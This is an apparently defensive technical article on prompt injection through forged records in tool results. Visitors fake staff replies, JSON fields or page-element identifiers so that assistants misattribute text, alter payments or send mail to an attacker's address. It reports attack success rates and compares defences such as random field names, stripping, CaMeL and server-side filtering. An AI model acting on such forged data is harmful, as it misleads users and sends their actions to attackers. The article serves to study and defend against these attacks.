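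A forged record may also be harder to discount than an ordinary lie, because it hides who is making the claim. A visitor can post false opening hours under their own name, and a model that knows a visitor wrote them can treat them with suspicion. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment by Thornton in which planted comments claimed that some code had already passed an audit. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

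### Why a parser finds the boundary and a model may not

JSON puts quotation marks around each piece of text. If a visitor's comment contains a quotation mark, the server's JSON library adds a backslash in front of it so that a parser reads the mark as part of the comment. The parser starts at the first character and tracks whether it is inside a piece of text, so the comment's length and content cannot change where the next field begins.

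A parser treats an escaped quotation mark as part of a field's text, but no rule forces a language model to do the same. The model has learned from many examples what the end of a field usually looks like, and an escaped quotation mark looks a lot like one that ends a field. In the JSON tests by Choi and colleagues, the models often reported the attacker's version even though the attacker's quotation marks were escaped correctly and a parser would have read every record properly.

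Escaping works against SQL injection because the database reacts only to exact characters, but a model may also react to rough imitations of them. When Choi and colleagues replaced the usual characters with others, including some with no special function in JSON, the attack success rate for GPT-5.2 stayed between 35.8% and 43.3%.

There is evidence that models have a similar weakness in telling speakers apart. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, whose text it was processing. The classifiers mostly identified text written in the style of a user as the user's, even when the tags marked it as a tool result. The study covered whole roles, not fields in a record, but a model that judges origin by style could easily misjudge both.

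Models also have difficulty with structured data when nobody is attacking them. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on JSON tool results and found that even the leading ones had difficulty. *LatentMD* (2026) tested how nine models write structured output, and 38% of the outputs in its main experiment had the right content but broken Markdown boundaries. The models wrote JSON reliably in that test, so JSON may be safer for a model to write than to read.

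### Random field names and stripped punctuation

Choi and colleagues built their test on the work of Kate and colleagues. The test has 112 JSON cases drawn from calendars, shared files, emails, paper reviews, and GitHub issues and comments. The questions were simple, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data. All six models tested date from the second half of 2025.

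They tried two defences. The first adds a random ending to every field name, and the prompt tells the model to trust only fields with that ending. A record from the museum might look like this:

```json
{
  "account_q4m8zt": "user_2291",
  "role_q4m8zt": "visitor",
  "text_q4m8zt": "Lovely café, slow lifts."
}
```

This works like a random boundary around a whole page, except that it distinguishes the parts of the result from one another.

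The other defence strips quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from every field that an outsider can write. Both defences worked on JSON, but stripping did much more damage to ordinary answers:

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Random names | Stripping | Benign utility: no defence | Random names | Stripping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 84.8% | 83.9% | 67.9% |
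| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.2% | 74.1% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 84.8% | 83.9% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 72.3% |

The percentages imply 67 attacks per model, so 3.0% means two successes. Attack success rates under the two defences differ too little to matter.

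Stripping lowered each model's utility by between 10 and 17 percentage points. Many characters can pass for a boundary, so the program has to remove a wide range of them, including some that legitimate text uses. A web address or a file path is often useless without its punctuation. If a museum visitor posts a link to a map of the step-free entrances, the assistant may be unable to give the user a working link.

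With random names, the OpenAI and Google models lost less than one point, but Claude Opus 4.5 lost seven and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost five. Opus lost only slightly more with stripping.

Even when the attacker's text included the correct random ending, success on JSON stayed between 0% and 3.0%. If the defence worked only because the ending was secret, success should have returned to near the undefended rate. Perhaps the unusual names or the extra sentence in the prompt made the models pay more attention to the structure. The test changed both together, so it can't show which mattered.

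### Web pages and secret identifiers

Secrecy mattered a great deal in the web-page test. An assistant that operates a browser often receives a list of the page's elements, each with an identifier, and clicks a button by giving its identifier. The undefended lists numbered the elements in order, so an attacker could predict the numbers. The format also had no escaping, so a visitor could write text that exactly imitated an entry.

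As a defence, Choi and colleagues replaced the numbers with random identifiers. The table shows the attack success rates:

| Model | Predictable numbers | Random and secret | Random but known to the attacker | Stripping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% |
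| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 18.3% |

Random identifiers didn't reduce benign utility, which stayed between 97.8% and 100%. Stripping lowered it to between 67.2% and 80.6% and still let some attacks through with three of the models.

For four models, the attack worked more often with a known random identifier than with a predictable number. The difference might be chance, because the percentages are consistent with as few as 15 attacks per model. Either way, the defence offers no protection once the attacker knows the identifiers. A tool should therefore choose new ones each time it reads a page, and keep them out of anything the page's author can see.

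While the identifiers stay secret, one that a visitor made up will almost certainly match nothing on the page. Ordinary code in the browser tool can therefore also block the click, even if the model outputs a command to make it.

### GPT-5.2 as an agent

Because answering one question about one record is simpler than carrying out a task, Choi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 on 96 AgentDojo tasks, with tool results in JSON. They used the benchmark's 935 existing instruction attacks and added 108 in which outside text posed as trusted data.

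Without any added defence, about two of the 935 instruction attacks (0.2%) succeeded against the agent, compared with 53 of the 108 attacks that used forged data (49.1%).

The comparison is a little unfair because AgentDojo's instruction attacks were already public, so OpenAI could have trained GPT-5.2 to resist similar ones, while the forgeries were new. The gap might shrink if developers train their models on this kind of attack too. But the gap shows that a low score on a standard injection benchmark is weak evidence that a model can keep track of who wrote what.

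The next table gives the results for the data attacks. A dash means the study plots benign utility in a chart without stating the number.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier looks for injections in the input | 50.0% | – |
| LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck | A model checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% | – |
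| IsolateGPT | A planner decides the steps, and separate agents carry them out | 40.7% | – |
| Random field names | The prompt tells the model to trust only names with the right ending | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL without policies | A quarantined model reads outside text into variables | 25.0% | – |
| CaMeL, normal mode | The interpreter also checks where values came from | 23.1% | – |
| Progent | A policy limits tool calls and their arguments | 22.2% | 81.4% |
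| CaMeL, strict mode | The interpreter also tracks indirect influence | 0.0% | 36.5% |

The classifier flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks. It flagged none of the 108 data attacks, because it screened for text that sounds like a command and forged records sound like real ones.

AlignmentCheck had a different problem. When a user asks the agent to pay a friend, the proposed payment fits the request even if the account number is false. The checker allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a human. The reason it gave was correct in only one of those 14 cases, so in the other 13 the reviewer would have been looking for the wrong problem.

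Random field names did much worse here than in the simpler test. When the agent needed one particular field, most forged values failed because their field names lacked the right ending. The attacks that succeeded added a false item to a list the agent used as a whole, such as the transactions in an account. When the user asked for the total, the agent included the false transaction even though its field names were wrong. A parser would have left it out, so a tool that returned the total itself would have avoided the mistake.

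Progent was slightly more secure than random names and slightly less useful. Random names are simpler to add because they need no policy for each tool.

### Why a second model doesn't help by itself

CaMeL without its policies is essentially the dual-model design, and a quarter of the data attacks still succeeded against it. The same weakness let a false booking address through. If the user asks the assistant to email the address that museum staff gave for wheelchair bookings, the quarantined model may take the address from a visitor's imitation of a staff reply. The attack only needs to change a value in an action the user wanted.

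CaMeL's normal mode should catch the mistake by checking the address's origin, but the tested version sometimes dropped its labels. Choi and colleagues considered this a bug and reported it to CaMeL's developers. Normal mode's 23.1% is therefore a result for the tested code rather than the design, and a repaired version might do considerably better.

Strict mode stopped every attack but blocked more than half of the agent's ordinary work. Stopping every attack also depended on the policies, which the researchers extended to cover unsafe values in the answer shown to the user.

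### Who may decide what

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, judge whether a false value counts as an attack by asking who owns each piece of a tool result and what that owner has the authority to state or decide. For example, a job applicant can describe their own qualifications in a CV, but can't announce that the personnel department has approved the appointment. Similarly, a company can change the amount on its own bill, but the sender of an unrelated email can't.

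On the museum page, visitors have authority over their own opinions, and the museum over its hours and its staff's replies. A visitor may call the lifts slow, even if they are fast, but may not pose as a member of staff.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish attacks that add an action from attacks that alter one the user asked for, for example by changing the recipient of a payment. In their tests on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated consumer apps, altering an action worked more often than adding one. The attacker was a model that could rewrite its text up to 12 times after seeing what the agent did.

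Spotlighting helped in these tests, but not enough to rely on. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, it reduced attack success on AppWorld from 50.0% to 25.0%, while benign utility fell only from 82.5% to 80.4%. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work from a command line, it reduced attack success only from 44.4% to 37.8%.

The study is the best available hint about newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 resisted better than the other models tested, but attacks on each of them still succeeded more than 20% of the time on AppWorld. Many of these attacks tried to persuade the agent in ways other than forging records, so the results can't show whether, or how often, a 2026 model would still confuse a visitor's text with an author field. The rates that Choi and colleagues measured apply only to the models they tested, and a developer should repeat the test on any newer one.

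### What a server's author can do

Some protections don't depend on the model. If the user wants only the staff's replies, the museum tool can accept a role as an argument and discard every other record before it returns anything. The server's code reads the role from the website's database, where a forged staff reply is still stored as the text of a visitor's comment, so the server discards it. The forged text can still reach the model if a member of staff quotes the visitor's comment in a genuine reply.

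The same approach works for counts, totals and searches by author. A model has to work out where each record ends before it can count the records, whereas the server already has these boundaries.

When the assistant needs the comments themselves, the server should send the trusted fields separately from the text. This requires knowing which fields can be trusted. An account number assigned by the website is a good candidate, but a display name isn't, because a visitor may be able to choose "Museum Staff". Choi and colleagues also class file names and event titles as untrusted, even though they look like metadata, because outsiders can write them.

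Separate fields help most when the host's code uses them, because a model that reads the whole JSON result has to work out again where each field starts and ends.

SPILLWAY, a defence by Lim and colleagues that checks each action's destination, shows how a host could avoid this. Before turning a tool result into text, ordinary code collects the values of fields that identify someone, such as an email's sender, but never anything from a subject or body. When the agent proposes to send something, the code allows it if the user named the recipient, or if the recipient is among the collected values and doesn't also appear in free text. Other rules, and in some cases a separate model, can approve an action that fails this check.

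In tests on AgentDojo with three older or smaller models, the standard instruction attack never redirected an action to the attacker. Average benign utility was 52.2% with the defence and 54.0% without it. Lim and colleagues did not test forged records like those of Choi and colleagues, but the lookup should refuse an address that appears only in a forged record, because a parser still treats that address as part of the comment.

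The lookup can't help if the attacker legitimately controls an identifying field. For example, someone who emails the user puts their own, genuine address in the sender field. The lookup also doesn't cover what the assistant tells the user, so a summary could still present a visitor's words as the museum's.

Random endings on field names are hard to add in an MCP server because the names would no longer match the server's published description of its results. The host is better placed to add them because it can check the result against the published names first, add the endings only to the copy that the model reads, and explain them in its own instructions.

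A general page reader like Fetch can't use this defence, which works only for data with named fields or identifiers. Fetch returns Markdown, in which a staff member's name and a visitor's comment are both text from the page. A tool written for one website can take the author from the site's own records or markup. A general page reader should present the page as a single piece of outside text, and the host shouldn't treat any name in it as proof of who wrote something.

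When the host asks the user to approve an action, it should also show the recipient and the source of the address from its own records, so that the user can see that the address came from a visitor's comment. If the model writes the explanation instead, the forged record may lead it to attribute the address to the museum's staff, which would give the user a good reason to approve the action.
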